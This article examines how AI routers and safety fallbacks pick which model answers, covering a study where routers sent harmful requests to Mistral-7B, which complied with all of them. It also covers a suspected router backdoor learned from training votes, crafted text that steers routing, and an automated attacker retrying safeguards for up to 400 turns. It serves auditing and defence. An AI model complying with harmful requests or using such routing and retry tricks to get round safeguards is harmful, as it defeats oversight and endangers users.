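| Open, retrained language model | GPT-4o, Mistral-7B | 48% |
| Random choice | GPT-4o, Mistral-7B | 50% |
| Bedrock, Claude models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku | 10% |
| Bedrock, Llama models | Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B | 69% |

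Mistral-7B complied with all of these requests, and GPT-4o refused them all. The first router would therefore have produced harmful replies to about 96% of them, compared with about 50% for random choice and none for GPT-4o alone. Harm rates can't be calculated for the Bedrock routers because the study doesn't report how often the models behind them complied. The test used only about 50 requests and models that are now old, and a newer small model might refuse more of the requests.

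The open routers learned from 80,000 comparisons in which people voted for the better of two replies, plus 120,000 artificial examples. The researchers found that 45 of 48 harmful requests sent to the weaker model closely resembled examples in the training data, and they raise the possibility of a backdoor. A more ordinary explanation is that when one model refuses a harmful request, the voter may prefer the model that complied, and the router then learns that the weaker model "wins" on such requests. An operator could check for this by examining the votes on harmful requests before training a router on them.

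Anthropic's fallback also sends dangerous requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, but that model is weaker only in ability and has been through safety training. Mistral-7B was both less capable and less willing to refuse. An operator who copies Anthropic's design but sends dangerous requests to a cheap, poorly guarded model could get the results in the first row.

Carefully worded text can also influence which model a router chooses, and researchers are studying defenses.

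### What operators owe users

People who pay for one model and get a reply from another should at least be able to find out. As Turley described ChatGPT's router, users could find out only by asking, and most people would not ask about a switch they had no reason to suspect. The switch could also do harm in emotional conversations. The Decoder notes that many users had formed attachments to GPT-4o and complained that GPT-5 was cold. Someone in distress who suddenly gets a more guarded reply may take it as a rejection if nothing on the screen explains the change.

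The main argument against telling users about a switch is that a notice helps attackers, who learn which wording triggered the classifier and can try again. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker did this for up to 400 turns, going back and restarting whenever the safeguards blocked it. But even without a notice, a determined attacker can often detect a switch from the quality of the reply, while an ordinary user usually can't. Despite the risk, Anthropic notifies users and names the model that answered. Users can act on that information without learning exactly which words triggered the classifier.

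Developers need a record of which model answered each request, as well as a notice. If an agent fails at step 30 of a task, its developer has to know whether the usual model or the fallback was running at that point. Anthropic's interface supplies much of this information, since it returns a category with each refusal and marks fallback replies. A useful log would include the model requested, the model that answered, the refusal category, the time and, if the provider reveals it, the classifier version. Keeping this log doesn't require storing the conversation. Anthropic does keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks and false positives, which intrudes on privacy more than a log of model names does.

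Outside tests are harder to repeat when a router can change without notice. When Fable 5 returned in July, many users were convinced it had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmark found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent test that uses harmless exam questions, describes its results as a snapshot because the routing can change unannounced. It runs Opus 4.8 as a control to help separate the effect of Fable 5's classifier from refusals that any Claude model might give.

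Testers also have to decide how to score a fallback. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and eight of them fall back. Fable solves 69 of the other 92, and Opus solves four of the eight:

| How the tester counts fallbacks | Score |
|---|---|
| Include Opus's answers | 73% |
| Count every fallback as a failure | 69% |
| Leave those tasks out | 75% |

The first score measures what app users get, and the second measures what developers get without automatic fallback. The third measures Fable only on the tasks its safeguards allow, which tend to exclude biology and cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis published the first score and Vals AI published the first two, so readers can compare their results only if they know which rule produced each score.

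To measure safety, the operator could run a similar test on a fixed set of harmless and dangerous requests and repeat it after every change to the classifier or the destination model. The operator would report how many harmless requests fell back, how many dangerous ones did not, and how severe each model's harmful replies were. Publishing the dangerous requests could help attackers, but the operator could give them to an outside auditor and publish only the totals, with the date and the versions tested.
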